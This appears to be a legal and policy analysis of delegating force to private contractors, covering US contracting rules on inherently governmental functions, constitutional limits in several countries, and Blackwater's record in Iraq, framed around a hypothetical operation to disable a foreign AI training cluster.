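Defendants accused of launching private wars have long claimed that the government secretly supported them. In 1806, William Smith stood trial for helping to send a ship from New York to start a revolution in Spanish Venezuela. He said that President Thomas Jefferson and Secretary of State James Madison had known and approved. Justice William Paterson ruled that this was no defense, because a president cannot authorize what a statute forbids, but the jury acquitted Smith anyway.

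In *Dellums v. Smith*, California congressman Ronald Dellums and two other plaintiffs asked a federal court to make the attorney general investigate whether President Ronald Reagan and other officials had broken the Neutrality Act by backing the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. Judge Stanley Weigel ordered an investigation in 1983 and later rejected the government's argument that the act could not apply to officials. An appeals court reversed the order in 1986 because the plaintiffs had no standing to sue, without deciding whether the act binds officials.

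The text supports Weigel, since section 960 applies to "whoever" launches an expedition and makes no exception for officials. The Justice Department's legal office took the opposite view in 1984. It reasoned that Congress passed the act to keep private people from interfering with the government's foreign policy, not to stop the government from conducting its own. The office's view has the practical advantage, because the Justice Department decides whom to prosecute.

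A company that disabled the foreign cluster in the deniable arrangement would be in a weak legal position under either view. Its best defense would be that officials had approved the operation, but those officials would have strong reasons to deny it, and Paterson's ruling suggests that their approval would not help much anyway. A company with a signed contract could at least prove whose operation it was. Under the commissioned arrangement, Congress could write an exception into the statute that authorized the letter of marque.

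The contra war also showed how the government's own conduct can weaken the statute. While the Enterprise, a private network run from the White House, was supplying the rebels, other Americans were helping them independently, and prosecutors charged several of them under section 960. In 1989 a federal judge in Florida dismissed the charges because he found that the United States had been supporting a war against Nicaragua, so the two countries were not "at peace", as the statute required.

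## What does United States law forbid agencies to contract out?

Federal agencies may not hire contractors for inherently governmental functions, and since 2011 the executive branch's list of those functions has included combat. But the officials who apply the ban are mostly the ones who want the work done, and people injured by contractors have little chance of enforcing it in court.

### An exception to a policy of buying from companies

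The ban began as an exception to a policy that favored contractors. In 1966 the White House budget office, now the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), issued Circular A-76, which directed agencies to rely on private companies for commercial goods and services. Later versions used the term "inherently governmental" for work outside this policy. Since 2003 agencies have had to classify all their activities as commercial or inherently governmental, and to have their own personnel do the inherently governmental work.

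For a long time, most agencies ignored the circular. The Congressional Research Service's *Definitions of “Inherently Governmental Function” in Federal Procurement Law and Guidance* quotes a House subcommittee chairman who complained in 1998 that not one agency outside the Defense Department was holding the public-private competitions the circular called for. The proposed Freedom from Government Competition Act would have barred agencies from doing anything a private company could do for them. Congress passed a much milder version, the Federal Activities Inventory Reform Act of 1998, or FAIR Act. It requires agencies to publish a list of their commercial activities every year and defines inherently governmental functions so that agencies know what to leave off.

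The FAIR Act defines inherently governmental functions but does not forbid agencies to contract them out. The executive branch wrote that ban, which is in Circular A-76 and in the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the main rulebook for federal purchasing.

### The definition and its five limbs

Under the FAIR Act, a function is inherently governmental if it is "so intimately related to the public interest as to require performance" by federal employees. Alone, this is circular, since it amounts to saying that employees must do the work that requires employees. The act goes on to explain that such functions involve either discretion in applying federal authority or value judgments in making decisions for the government. They include interpreting and carrying out the laws so as to:

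- commit the government to a course of action, or rule one out, through a contract, regulation, order or other means;
- determine, protect and advance American economic, political, territorial, property or other interests by military or diplomatic action, court proceedings, contract management or otherwise;
- significantly affect the life, liberty or property of private persons;
- commission, appoint, direct or control federal officers or employees; or
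- exert ultimate control over federal property and money.

The act normally excludes gathering information and giving advice, along with routine internal services such as mail rooms, cafeterias and building security.

The use of force abroad fits the parts of the definition that cover military action and effects on life, liberty and property. An attack on the foreign training cluster would advance American interests by something close to military action. If a private laboratory owned the cluster, the attack would also destroy the property of private persons, a phrase the wording doesn't restrict to Americans. A contractor who drives a fuel truck through a town falls outside the definition, even though his driving can affect life and property, because he isn't applying government authority or deciding anything on the government's behalf. The hard cases are about whether a contractor is doing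 either of those things, and the act gives little more guidance on that question.

### Two tests, either of which is enough

In 2008 Congress told OMB to produce one definition of an inherently governmental function for every agency. The Office of Federal Procurement Policy (2011), a part of OMB, responded with Policy Letter 11-01. More than 30,000 people had commented on its draft, nearly all with the same form letter, which asked the office to reserve all security work, intelligence work and weapons repair for federal employees. The office declined and kept the FAIR Act's definition.

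The letter added a procedure. An agency first checks whether a statute or the letter's list identifies the function as inherently governmental. If so, the agency may not consider a contractor. If not, the agency applies two tests, and a function that meets either one is inherently governmental.

Under one test, based on the nature of the function, work is governmental if it exercises the sovereign powers of the United States, however little discretion it involves. The letter's examples are representing the country in an intergovernmental body, arresting a person and sentencing a convicted criminal to prison. A contractor can't serve an arrest warrant, even though the officer who serves it may have no choice about whom to arrest. Some commenters asked the office to explain what "sovereign" meant. The office made only minimal changes and conceded that the value of the test "may be limited".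 The test works well for tasks that resemble the examples but helps little with others.

The other test concerns discretion. Contractors use judgment all the time, and the letter permits that. Their discretion becomes a problem when it commits the government to one course of action where others were available. Even then, a contractor may do the work if existing policies, orders or other guidance set a range of acceptable decisions and subject the contractor's choices to "meaningful oversight" and, whenever necessary, an official's final approval.

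The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, had used similar reasoning when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission wanted a contractor to write, give and grade the licensing exams for reactor operators. GAO concluded that this work was not inherently governmental, because the commission's detailed guidelines left the contractor no room for value judgments and the commission's own staff would decide who got a license.

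Under the letter, an official's formal approval is not enough if the contractor's work is so extensive, or so close to the finished product, that it effectively preempts the official's decision. The office wrote that review "cannot be a 'rubber stamp'" by a government that depends completely on the contractor's superior knowledge. An official who signs a company's target package without being able to question it fails that standard.

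### When there is no time to ask

The letter directs agencies to consider whether time constraints, the operational environment or other conditions would limit their ability to manage a contractor or to withhold approval. If so, using government personnel "may be the only way" for officials to keep control. The letter gives the example of security in a volatile, high-risk place, which may be inherently governmental if the responsible official cannot foresee what the guards will face and so cannot specify how they should respond.

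An agency can't always solve the problem by supervising more closely. Federal rules generally forbid unauthorized "personal services" contracts, under which a contractor's staff in effect become government employees. Under the letter, if an agency could keep control only by directing the contractor's staff that closely, it should not contract out the function. This can easily happen with fast and dangerous work, where supervision loose enough to comply with the personal services rule leaves the decision to the contractor.

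A few commenters had proposed a more direct "principal-agent" test. It would have reserved for federal employees any function that creates serious risks when outsiders perform it, because the government would find it hard to control them well enough. The office agreed that risk underlies the idea of reserving work for federal employees. But it rejected the test because it thought the test would probably not identify significantly different functions and might confuse agencies about what they could contract out.

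These reasons are not very strong. The office gave no examples to show that the results would be the same, and "sovereign powers" is hardly clearer than "serious risks". A better argument for its position is that officials under pressure to deliver a service tend to underestimate its risks, and a fixed list leaves them less to estimate. But the paragraph on volatile environments restores much of the rejected test, since both depend on whether the government can control the contractor in practice. Unlike the rejected test, the paragraph applies through the test of discretion, so an agency that doesn't think a guard's choices commit the government to anything may never consider whether it can control the guard.

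### Prisons, advice and other work near the line

With extra supervision, agencies may contract out functions that come close to being inherently governmental, which the letter calls "closely associated" functions. Most of the examples are office work, such as drafting policy papers, giving legal advice and helping to evaluate bids. But the list also includes detaining and transporting prisoners, and protecting officials on non-military national security details.

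The rule does not reserve all coercive power for officials. It treats arresting someone as inherently governmental, but not holding that person in a cell. The distinction has some logic, because an arrest begins the government's claim over a person, while a jailer carries out someone else's decision. But a guard who decides when to use force on a prisoner, or whom to put in isolation, affects that person's liberty as much as many arresting officers do.

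Before contracting for work closely associated with inherently governmental functions, a civilian agency must give special consideration to using its own employees, and the Defense Department has a similar duty. An agency that chooses a contractor anyway must limit the contractor's discretion and assign enough qualified employees to oversee the work. It must also address conflicts of interest and make sure the public can tell the contractor's employees from officials where the two might be confused.

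The letter separately covers "critical" functions, which an agency needs to control its own mission. Companies may perform them, but the agency must keep enough skilled employees to manage the work and to continue it if the contractor defaults. This requirement addresses the worry about dependence raised by Weber's account of feudal vassals. An agency would fail it if none of its employees understood the hackers' code, even if an official approved every break-in.

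### Combat, including by computer

The 2010 draft of the policy letter did not list combat. The office added it to the final version because it concluded that combat was a clear example of work so closely tied to the public interest that only federal employees should do it, and that listing it would clarify which work agencies can't contract out. The letter doesn't define combat or mention computer attacks.

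The Defense Department has a more specific rule, Instruction 1100.22, which sets out which of its jobs must go to military personnel, which to civilian employees and which may go to contractors. Criterion A reserves government-authorized combat for the military, so even the department's civilian employees may not do it. The instruction expressly includes destructive capabilities in offensive cyber operations. It also covers people who operate weapons from outside the war zone, such as missile and drone crews, so being far from the target does not exempt a hacker.

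The instruction lets contractors provide technical advice on weapons and other support that involves no discretion, even in direct support of combat. A company may therefore write an exploit, maintain the servers and explain to an officer how the code behaves. The instruction reserves a bomber crew's jobs for the military because the crew operates the weapon, even though it may have no say in choosing the target. On the same reasoning, the person who launches a destructive attack on a cooling system must be a member of the military. An aggressive reading would treat a contractor who types in commands exactly as an officer dictates them as support too, but that is hard to reconcile with the rule for bomber crews.

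The instruction is still in force. It dates from April 12, 2010, and the department amended it on December 1, 2017. *DoW Instructions*, the official list kept by the Department of War (the Defense Department's current name), includes it alongside documents issued as recently as August 31, 2026.

This is an internal policy, however, so the department can rewrite it without asking Congress, and a statute permitting contractor cyber operations, such as the pilot program in the Senate's defense bill, could override it. It also binds only that department. The Justice Department and Homeland Security, which the August 2026 memorandum put in charge of private hacking operations, are subject only to the general rules. A lawyer for either agency could argue that wrecking a cluster in peacetime is not "combat", but would also have to argue that secretly destroying property in another country on the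 government's behalf is not an exercise of sovereign power, which looks much harder to win.

### A guard contract in a war zone

Suppose a civilian agency has an office in a city at war. It wants a company to guard its compound's gate and escort staff when they drive to meetings across town. Blackwater, whose guards opened fire in a crowded Baghdad square in 2007, held a contract for such escorts.

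The agency first checks the policy letter's list, which reserves three kinds of security work for the government. Contractors may not provide security in direct support of combat as part of a larger armed force. They may not reinforce soldiers, police or other guards who are already in combat. They also may not provide security where the responsible federal official judges that the operation has "significant potential" to turn into combat. If American troops are present, the official should consult their commander. Contractors may always defend themselves or others against an imminent threat of death or serious injury.

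If insurgents regularly ambush vehicles on the road to the ministry, an honest official should conclude that the escorts could end up in combat, and that rules out the contract. If attacks are rare and the official decides that the potential for combat is not significant, the contract must still pass both tests, because the office warned that leaving some security work off the list did not mean that contractors could do it.

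Guarding is not sovereign in nature if the guards may shoot only to save a life, because they are using much the same right of self-defense that other people have. The answer changes if the contract requires the guards to run a checkpoint where they stop local people, search their cars and detain anyone suspicious, because detaining suspects there looks very much like arrest. The agency would have to take that task out of the contract or give it to officials.

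The discretion test is harder to apply. The guards' work at the gate probably passes, because the agency can give them fairly complete instructions and a security officer can overrule them. The instructions tell them to inspect passes, keep vehicles behind the barrier, and call the officer, who is a minute away, if someone refuses to leave.

When a car speeds toward the convoy, a guard has perhaps three seconds to decide whether the driver is a bomber or an ordinary commuter. The agency can set rules in advance, for example that the guard must signal first and then aim at the engine, and it can investigate afterward. But nobody can approve or overrule the shot in the moment, and a wrong one may kill a family and set off a diplomatic crisis. Where the rules settle most situations, the company could fairly argue that the guard is only carrying out a policy the agency has already chosen. Where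 the threats are too varied for that, the letter's passage on volatile environments applies, and government personnel should escort the convoy.

So the same contract can contain lawful and unlawful tasks, which is why the letter advises agencies to judge each activity separately. The weak point is that the official who must judge how likely combat is along a road also has to get staff to their meetings and has no federal guards to send.

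### Who can enforce the rule?

Policy Letter 11-01 states that it creates no right enforceable against the United States. Circular A-76 contains a similar clause with narrow exceptions. The Congressional Research Service found that courts had rejected challenges based on the circular, some because Congress had not authorized OMB to make binding law in that form and others because the plaintiffs lacked standing.

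The FAR has more legal force, since agencies adopted it after public notice and comment and courts generally treat it as binding. But under the FAR, the definition of an inherently governmental function is "a policy determination, not a legal determination". Agencies may also deviate from the FAR if they follow certain procedures.

A dispute over air traffic control showed how much the classification of a function as inherently governmental depends on policy. In December 2000, President Bill Clinton declared by executive order that providing air traffic services was inherently governmental. President George W. Bush removed that declaration with another order in June 2002, although the work of guiding airplanes had not changed.

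GAO considers such questions when agency officials ask whether they may spend money on a contract, or when a bidder protests. It looks closely at how much supervision the contractor will actually receive. When the General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for much of the government, wanted to contract out seven parts of its transportation audits, GAO found two parts inherently governmental and two commercial, and could not clearly classify the other three. GAO has treated "making preemptive or other attacks" as inherently governmental and guard services as commercial. But its rulings on protests do not bind agencies, and bidders seldom have reason to argue that the work they want cannot be contracted out.

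Courts have mostly deferred to the executive branch. In *Arrowhead Metals, Ltd. v. United States*, a court agreed that coining money is inherently governmental because the Constitution gives that power to Congress. But it let the U.S. Mint decide whether stamping the blank discs for coins counted as coining, partly to stay out of a dispute between Congress and the executive.

In constitutional cases, judges have been more willing to call a function governmental, and they have done so for police services, elections and prosecutors' decisions. Even such a finding may not stop an agency from hiring a contractor, because it changes the legal duties that come with the work without deciding who may do it. If a court finds that a private guard is performing a governmental function, for example, the guard may have to respect the same constitutional rights that a police officer does, and may be able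 to claim some of the government's immunity from lawsuits.

Congress can limit contracting more effectively by declaring a function inherently governmental by statute, as it did for operating the Army Corps of Engineers' hydroelectric plants, or by refusing to fund a contract. It has sometimes taken weaker action on armed contractors. In 2008, for example, it expressed only a nonbinding "sense" that Pentagon regulations should keep private security contractors from performing inherently governmental functions in combat areas.

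In practice, enforcement rests with the agency's own contracting staff and with OMB, which can review and change an agency's classification. A contracting officer can still refuse to sign a contract, and an inspector general or a congressional committee can embarrass an agency that ignored its own standards. These checks work better when an agency has been careless than when the White House wants the contract to go ahead.

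The FAR's provisions on inherently governmental functions are also limited to contracts for services, so of the four arrangements for disabling the cluster, they clearly cover only the contracted one. If Congress authorized a letter of marque by statute, the FAR could not prohibit it.

### The rewrite of the purchasing rules

In April 2025 President Donald Trump ordered agencies to simplify the FAR and remove most provisions that no statute requires. According to the law firm Schwabe, the council in charge of the FAR released a new Part 7, which contains the rules on inherently governmental functions, on August 15, 2025. Agencies then began using the new text through class deviations, which are temporary departures from the old text.

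The new text, published as *FAR Overhaul*, still provides that "Contracts must not be used to perform inherently governmental functions". Before an agency seeks bids, an official must still certify in writing that none of the work is inherently governmental, and OMB may still review agencies' decisions. The text also keeps a list of closely associated functions, including prisoner detention.

The council deleted the subpart on competitions between contractors and federal employees under Circular A-76. Koses (2025) explains in *FAR Class Deviation for FAR Part 7*, a memorandum to the General Services Administration's buyers, that Congress has blocked those competitions since 2008. The deletion removed the part of the regulation that grew out of the original push to hire companies but kept the exception to that push.

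The procurement office planned in 2011 to bring the FAR into line with its Policy Letter 11-01. The rewritten FAR's list of forbidden functions includes the command of military forces but still omits combat and security work that may turn into combat. The omission does not make it lawful to contract out this work, because the list is not exhaustive and Koses counts the policy letter among the requirements that the rewrite retains. However, the clearest statement on combat is still in the policy letter, which nobody can enforce in court.

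On June 23, 2026, the council proposed four rules to begin making the rewrite permanent, with comments due a month later, the SBA Office of Advocacy announced. The proposal covering Part 7 would remove a clause on the "Right of First Refusal of Employment", according to a notice in the Federal Register (2026). That clause protected federal employees who lost their jobs when a contractor took over their work, and it has little use without the competitions.

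Another proposed rule could matter more. Under a new section 1.109, every part of the FAR that no statute requires would expire after four years unless the council renewed it, although Schwabe notes that the text would stay in the FAR until the council formally removed it. The FAIR Act requires agencies to list their commercial activities but does not forbid them to contract out the rest, so the ban could apparently lapse. Several defense contracting statutes use the FAR's definition of an inherently governmental function, which gives the council a practical reason to renew the definition but would not oblige it to renew the ban.

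## Do constitutions limit the handing of force to private parties?

Constitutional limits bind both the officials who can rewrite a purchasing rule and the legislature that can override one. The United States Constitution does not generally ban private force. It expressly provides for one kind, and the limits American courts have drawn from the Constitution mostly concern who authorizes and supervises the private party. Some other countries have firmer limits. Israeli judges stopped a private prison before it opened, Indian judges disarmed a force of civilian auxiliaries, and the constitutions of Finland and Germany reserve much coercive work for public bodies or public servants.

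### Who may license private force

Article I of the U.S. Constitution gives Congress the power to "grant Letters of Marque and Reprisal", in the same clause as the power to declare war, and forbids the states to grant them. The framers evidently accepted that private ships would fight for the country, and they wanted the national legislature to decide when. Congress last gave this power to a president in 1863, when Abraham Lincoln received it, but he never used it.

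A president therefore cannot issue a letter of marque alone. Lawyers disagree about whether the clause also applies when a president gets private people to attack a foreign country without such a letter. The legal scholar Jules Lobel argued in 1986 that it covers hostilities short of full war, so Congress must authorize the attack. Thomas Jefferson gave this broad reading some early support in 1793, when he wrote as secretary of state that the right of reprisal belonged to Congress, not the executive. C. Kevin Marshall argued in 1997 that the phrase was a technical term for commissions to capture property, mainly at sea. On this narrow reading, the clause does not apply to hired soldiers or saboteurs, and a president who wants to use them needs whatever authority he would need to send troops.

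A company that destroys a foreign training cluster doesn't capture any property or bring it before a prize court, so on the narrow reading it needs no letter of marque. That reading fits the constitutional text better, but the result is odd because a president would need permission from Congress to let a shipowner seize a cargo of sugar, but not to let a company blow up the port. The Supreme Court has never chosen between the two readings.

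On either reading, Congress has considerable control once it has legislated. In 1799 it authorized the seizure of American ships sailing to French ports, and President John Adams's administration told naval captains to stop ships coming from French ports as well. Captain George Little seized the *Flying Fish*, a Danish ship, after she left a French port. In *Little v. Barreme* (1804) the Supreme Court held Little liable for damages because the president's instructions could not legalize a seizure that Congress had not authorized. A contractor acting on a president's instructions would hardly be better protected than a naval officer.

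### Private help under public control

Under the private nondelegation doctrine, when Congress gives a private body a share of government power, courts check that a public body stays in charge. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers, by agreement with the miners, set working hours for the whole industry. The Court objected that the law gave power over businesses to their own competitors.

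Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins*, the Court upheld another coal law. *Brief for the Federal Respondents* (Sauer, Shumate and colleagues, 2026), filed on the government's behalf, explains that boards of private producers could propose minimum prices, but a federal commission could approve, reject or change them. The Court applied the same idea in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). A private company helps the Federal Communications Commission run a fund for phone and internet service, partly by making the financial projections that the commission uses to decide what each carrier must pay. The Court found this lawful because the commission appoints the company's board, approves its budget and can revise its figures before they take effect.

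Federal appeals courts now disagree, in cases about horse racing, over how much control the government must keep over a private regulator. In 2020 Congress empowered a private corporation, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, to write and enforce national rules on doping and racetrack safety under the oversight of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, held the law unconstitutional in 2022 because the FTC could not overrule the Authority's policy choices. Congress then gave the FTC power to change the rules. All three appeals courts that have considered the amended rulemaking arrangement have accepted it, according to *Off to the Races* (2026), an overview by the law firm FBT Gibbons.

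The courts disagree about enforcement, which is closer to the use of force. In *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black*, Judge Duncan (2026) wrote for the Fifth Circuit on June 11 that the Authority could investigate, search, fine and sue people without the FTC's approval. In one case he described, three of its private investigators went to a woman's home to serve her with a doping notice and then searched her barn and her mother's car. The FTC can review a fine, but only after the search has happened. Duncan compared the system to a city that lets car enthusiasts pull over speeding drivers and write tickets, with the police department and the mayor reviewing the fines. The enthusiasts would be enforcing the law despite that review.

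The Sixth Circuit had upheld the same provisions in December 2025. Its chief judge, Jeffrey Sutton, wrote that the Authority "lacks the final say over rulemaking and enforcement", as Bloomberg Law's *Sixth Circuit Again Finds Horseracing Safety Law Constitutional* (2025) reports. The court reasoned that the FTC could restrict searches and subpoenas by rule in advance and reconsider any penalty from scratch. Duncan replied that Congress had given these enforcement powers to the Authority and that an agency cannot amend a statute. The Eighth Circuit had also upheld the provisions in 2024, but the Supreme Court vacated that ruling, and the Eighth Circuit had not issued a new one by July 2026. The Fifth Circuit has put its own decision on hold. On August 28 the government asked the Supreme Court to take up the Fifth Circuit case.

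The government's best example is a rule limiting how often a jockey may strike a horse. The Authority watches a video of the race and imposes a penalty, and the FTC can watch the same video and decide for itself. Sauer and colleagues argue that the Authority has in effect only made a recommendation. This argument is persuasive for a penalty that an official can suspend and cancel, but not for the destruction of a cooling system, which no official can undo by reviewing the evidence. If courts applied the doctrine to force, prior approval would therefore matter much more than it does in horse racing.

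The contracted arrangement for disabling the cluster would probably satisfy both courts, because an agency approves each operation before it begins. In the commissioned arrangement, the company looks more like Duncan's car enthusiasts, since it chooses when and how to attack and officials review the result. But the Constitution expressly lets Congress grant letters of marque, and that specific power should prevail over a doctrine that judges inferred from general ones. This analysis assumes that the doctrine applies to force used abroad. It may not, because the Supreme Court developed it in cases about domestic regulation, and judges tend to give the president more freedom in foreign affairs.

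### Must the people in charge be officers?

Opponents of private power can also invoke the Appointments Clause. It requires the president to appoint principal "Officers of the United States" with the Senate's consent, but Congress may let the president alone, the courts or department heads appoint lesser ones. Under *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), an officer is someone who exercises "significant authority pursuant to the laws of the United States". The Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, a nonprofit, chooses its own directors. A racetrack company, Gulf Coast Racing, asked the Supreme Court whether a "purportedly private" nonprofit could regulate a whole industry without appointments under the clause, according to SCOTUSblog's *Gulf Coast Racing, LLC v. Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, Inc*.

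The Reason Foundation's friend-of-the-court brief in *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black* argues that these directors are plainly officers because their authority is significant and continuing, whether or not they are nominally private. Berry (2026) takes the same position in *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause*. In 2007 the Justice Department's legal office also concluded that private status does not exempt someone with such authority from the clause.

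The Fifth Circuit rejected the argument. Duncan relied on *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corp.* (1995), in which the Supreme Court treated the passenger railroad Amtrak as part of the government. Congress had created Amtrak by a special law to pursue public goals, and the government kept permanent power to appoint most of its directors. The horseracing Authority, by contrast, was already a Delaware corporation when Congress passed the act, and the government appoints none of its board.

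On this view, the less control the government has over a company, the less the Appointments Clause applies to it. Gulf Coast objected that Congress could then give all executive power to a private corporation. Duncan answered that the nondelegation doctrine would prevent this, which is a fair reply as long as courts enforce that doctrine strictly. The argument for applying the Appointments Clause to a company that uses force would be strongest if the company chose targets year after year. A company hired for one operation has no continuing authority, and if an officer orders the attack, the company may not be exercising significant authority either.

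### A prison in Israel and a militia in India

In 2004 Israel's parliament authorized one privately run prison for 800 inmates, as an experiment. The company's staff could search prisoners and use force against them, and its governor could order a prisoner into isolation for up to 48 hours. State inspectors would supervise the prison, and the state kept the power to punish inmates for disciplinary offenses. The human rights division of an Israeli law and business college challenged the statute.

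Israel's Supreme Court struck down the law allowing a private prison in November 2009, by eight votes to one, after the company had built the prison. Court President Dorit Beinisch based the decision on the country's Basic Law: Human Dignity and Liberty. She reasoned that imprisonment already takes away a person's liberty, and that handing the prisoner to a for-profit company violates that liberty further. In her view, it also violates the prisoner's dignity, because it makes him a means for the company to earn money. The Basic Law permits proportionate limits on rights, but the majority held that saving public money could not justify this one. The majority did not find that prisoners would be treated worse than in a state prison.

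Justice Edmond Levy dissented because he thought the challenge was premature. The prison had not opened, and nobody could yet show that it would violate anyone's rights. He would have let the experiment begin and kept the power to step in later. His approach makes sense if the constitutional harm is abuse or neglect, which experience could reveal. Beinisch thought the transfer of power was itself the harm, so evidence that prisoners were treated well could not have changed her answer.

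The Indian case arose in Chhattisgarh, a state in central India that was fighting Maoist rebels. The state had appointed about 6,500 "special police officers", many of them young tribal villagers, and gave them guns, roughly two months of training and 3,000 rupees a month. Human rights groups accused the officers and Salwa Judum, a state-backed vigilante movement, of killing people and burning villages. The sociologist Nandini Sundar and two others sued.

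In *Nandini Sundar v. State of Chhattisgarh* (2011), the Supreme Court of India ordered the state to stop using special police officers against Maoist rebels and to take back their guns. It held that the practice violated the rights to equality and to life, including those of the young recruits, who faced the same dangers as regular police with far less schooling, training and pay. It added that policing is one of the "essential state functions" and that a state cannot carry it out through temporary forces under varying degrees of control.

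The recruits were formally officials, appointed by the police under a statute, so formal appointment is not enough under this ruling. But much of the reasoning depends on their poor training, and a company of highly paid specialists could argue that the objection does not apply to it. The state legislature responded within months with a law that created an auxiliary armed police force and moved many of the special officers into it. In May 2025 the Supreme Court held that passing this law was not contempt of court.

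### Finland and Germany

Section 124 of Finland's constitution lets parliament delegate public administrative tasks to private parties by statute, if this is necessary and does not endanger basic rights, legal remedies or good governance. But only public authorities may perform a task that involves "significant exercise of public powers". The bill that proposed the constitution gave the right to use force on one's own judgment as an example of such powers. Private guards can have limited powers under this rule, but an ordinary statute could not give a company independent authority to decide on an attack. Parliament's Constitutional Law Committee checks bills for such problems before they pass, so the limit usually takes effect without a lawsuit.

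Article 33(4) of Germany's Basic Law entrusts the regular exercise of sovereign authority, "as a rule", to public servants bound by a special duty of service and loyalty under public law. The Federal Constitutional Court considered the exceptions in 2012, after a man in a secure psychiatric hospital in Hesse complained that employees of a private-law company had locked him in his room. The court held that an exception needs a good reason and that saving money is not enough by itself. It upheld the arrangement in Hesse, where a public body owned the company and the state kept firm control of the staff, but a company with outside shareholders would be harder to defend.

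All four countries require the state to keep responsibility for serious coercion, but for different reasons. The Israeli ruling protects the prisoner, who could object even if every official approved the contract and supervised it well. Germany's article mainly protects reliable administration and a chain of command that leads back to elected politicians, which resembles the American concern with supervision. Finland's rule serves both purposes, because it limits who may hold strong powers and allows lesser delegations only if they respect people's rights. The Indian court also considered both, and added the rights of the people the state had armed.

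### Foreigners abroad

None of these decisions involved force outside the country. A foreign laboratory that lost its cluster would find it very hard to use American constitutional law. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2020), the Supreme Court said that foreign citizens outside United States territory have no rights under the Constitution. Limits on who may exercise power apply wherever the government acts, but the laboratory would still need a court willing to hear the case. In 1998 American missiles destroyed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan that the government linked to Osama bin Laden. The owner denied any link and sued, but in 2010 a federal appeals court in Washington dismissed his claims because judging them would have required it to second-guess the decision to strike.

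Israel's Basic Law protects the dignity of "any person", and India's constitution protects the life of any "person", citizen or not. But the Israeli and Indian rulings both concerned people within the state's own territory, and neither court decided what the state would owe a foreigner whom a contractor attacked abroad. Section 124 of Finland's constitution could prevent the delegation of force to such a contractor whoever the victim was, but the foreigner's protection would depend mainly on a parliamentary committee enforcing that limit.

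German law goes furthest. In a 2020 case about surveillance by the foreign intelligence service, the Federal Constitutional Court held that German authorities must respect basic rights abroad and that foreigners there can invoke them. Someone injured by a German contractor might cite that ruling and the 2012 decision to argue that a private company should never have had the job. But the only companies to which the Basic Law extends these rights are domestic ones, which the court has read to include those from elsewhere in the European Union, so an American or Chinese firm that owned the wrecked cluster could not claim that Germany had violated its constitutional right to property.

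## What happened when states hired Blackwater and Wagner?

The United States openly hired Blackwater, a security company, to guard its diplomats in Iraq. Russia used the Wagner Group, a private army, in Ukraine, Syria and Africa, and for years denied any connection with it. Men from both forces killed civilians. Incident reports, congressional testimony and trial records show in some detail what the US government knew and did about Blackwater. The evidence on Wagner is much patchier and comes mostly from UN investigators, journalists and Wagner's own leaders.

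### Guarding diplomats in Iraq

According to the Congressional Budget Office's *Contractors' Support of U.S. Operations in Iraq*, at least 190,000 people were working on American contracts in and around Iraq by early 2008, about one for every member of the US armed forces there. That ratio was at least 2.5 times as high as in any other major American war, though similar to the ratio in the Balkans in the 1990s. Most of these people did support work, such as cooking, driving and building. By another count, there were 25,000 to 30,000 security contractors in Iraq, including those who worked for the Iraqi government, foreign embassies and other companies. Probably about three-quarters of them carried weapons.

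Blackwater started in 1997 as a training business. Its federal contracts grew from less than $1 million in 2001 to more than $593 million in 2006, according to *Additional Information about Blackwater USA* (2007), a memorandum by the House Oversight Committee's Democratic staff. The State Department had too few agents of its own to protect its people in Iraq year after year, so it hired Blackwater to do the job in Baghdad, the most dangerous part of the country.

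Blackwater's owner, Erik Prince, told the House Oversight Committee in October 2007 that the State Department paid mostly fixed rates for each day a guard spent in Iraq. The department could penalize the company for leaving posts unfilled. Guards could use force only in defense, and the rules set out escalating steps for an approaching car: hand signals and shouting, then a flare, then shots into the radiator, then a shot through the middle of the windshield, and only then shots at the driver.

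This arrangement didn't reward guards for shooting, since Blackwater earned the same whether or not they fired. But the company would probably have lost its contract if an ambassador had died, whereas it faced few consequences when an Iraqi driver was killed. Prince testified that 27 of his employees had died in Iraq and that nobody they protected had. He described the job as getting the client away from "the X", the site of a planned ambush, and said that guards therefore could not stay behind to investigate. Leaving was a sound way to keep a diplomat alive, but it meant that Blackwater usually didn't know whether its guards had hit anyone.

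Some Blackwater teams also drove dangerously. On one round trip to the Oil Ministry in November 2005, a Blackwater motorcade collided with 18 vehicles. One of the company's men reported that the team's commander had openly admitted ordering the collisions "for no apparent reason". Blackwater dismissed two employees.

The State Department could have changed the incentives by punishing such conduct, but the committee's staff found no sign in the documents they reviewed that it had tried to restrain Blackwater. On Christmas Eve 2006, a drunken Blackwater employee shot dead a guard of Iraq's vice president. The department let the company fly the shooter home within 36 hours. A senior embassy official suggested paying the victim's family $250,000, but the department's security service objected that so large a sum might tempt Iraqis to get themselves killed. The family was offered $15,000. Blackwater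 fired and fined the shooter, which Prince said was all a private company could do. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Blackwater depicted as an aggressor* (2007), the company had by then fired 122 of its guards in Iraq, and none had faced legal proceedings.

### Nisour Square

On September 16, 2007, a car bomb exploded in Baghdad near an American diplomat Blackwater was guarding. The company sent a support team of 19 men in four armored vehicles to help with the evacuation. According to the federal appeals court ruling in *United States v. Slatten* (D.C. Cir. 2017), the team's leader ignored an order to meet the main team at a checkpoint and took the convoy to Nisour Square, a busy traffic circle, to block it off.

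Two or three minutes after the traffic stopped, someone in the convoy shot Ahmed Haithem Ahmed Al-Rubia'y, a medical student driving a white Kia, in the forehead. A Blackwater analyst had warned days earlier that a car of this type might carry a bomb. Two Iraqi policemen ran to the Kia and signaled to the convoy to stop shooting. When the car rolled forward, the guards fired on it with guns and grenades, killing Al-Rubia'y's mother, who was his passenger. They then shot at people hiding or running away. One guard got out of his vehicle and shot a man who had his hands up. Someone in the convoy had radioed that the team was under fire, but other members could not see any attackers.

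Sources differ on how many people died. A federal judge put the number at 14 in a 2019 opinion in *United States v. Slatten*. According to the Justice Department, the same judge said at one guard's resentencing that 13 people were killed and 17 injured. *The Nation* reported at least 17 killed, which was also the Iraqi government's figure. The lower numbers probably include only victims whom prosecutors could name and whose deaths they could prove in court.

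### Who could try the guards?

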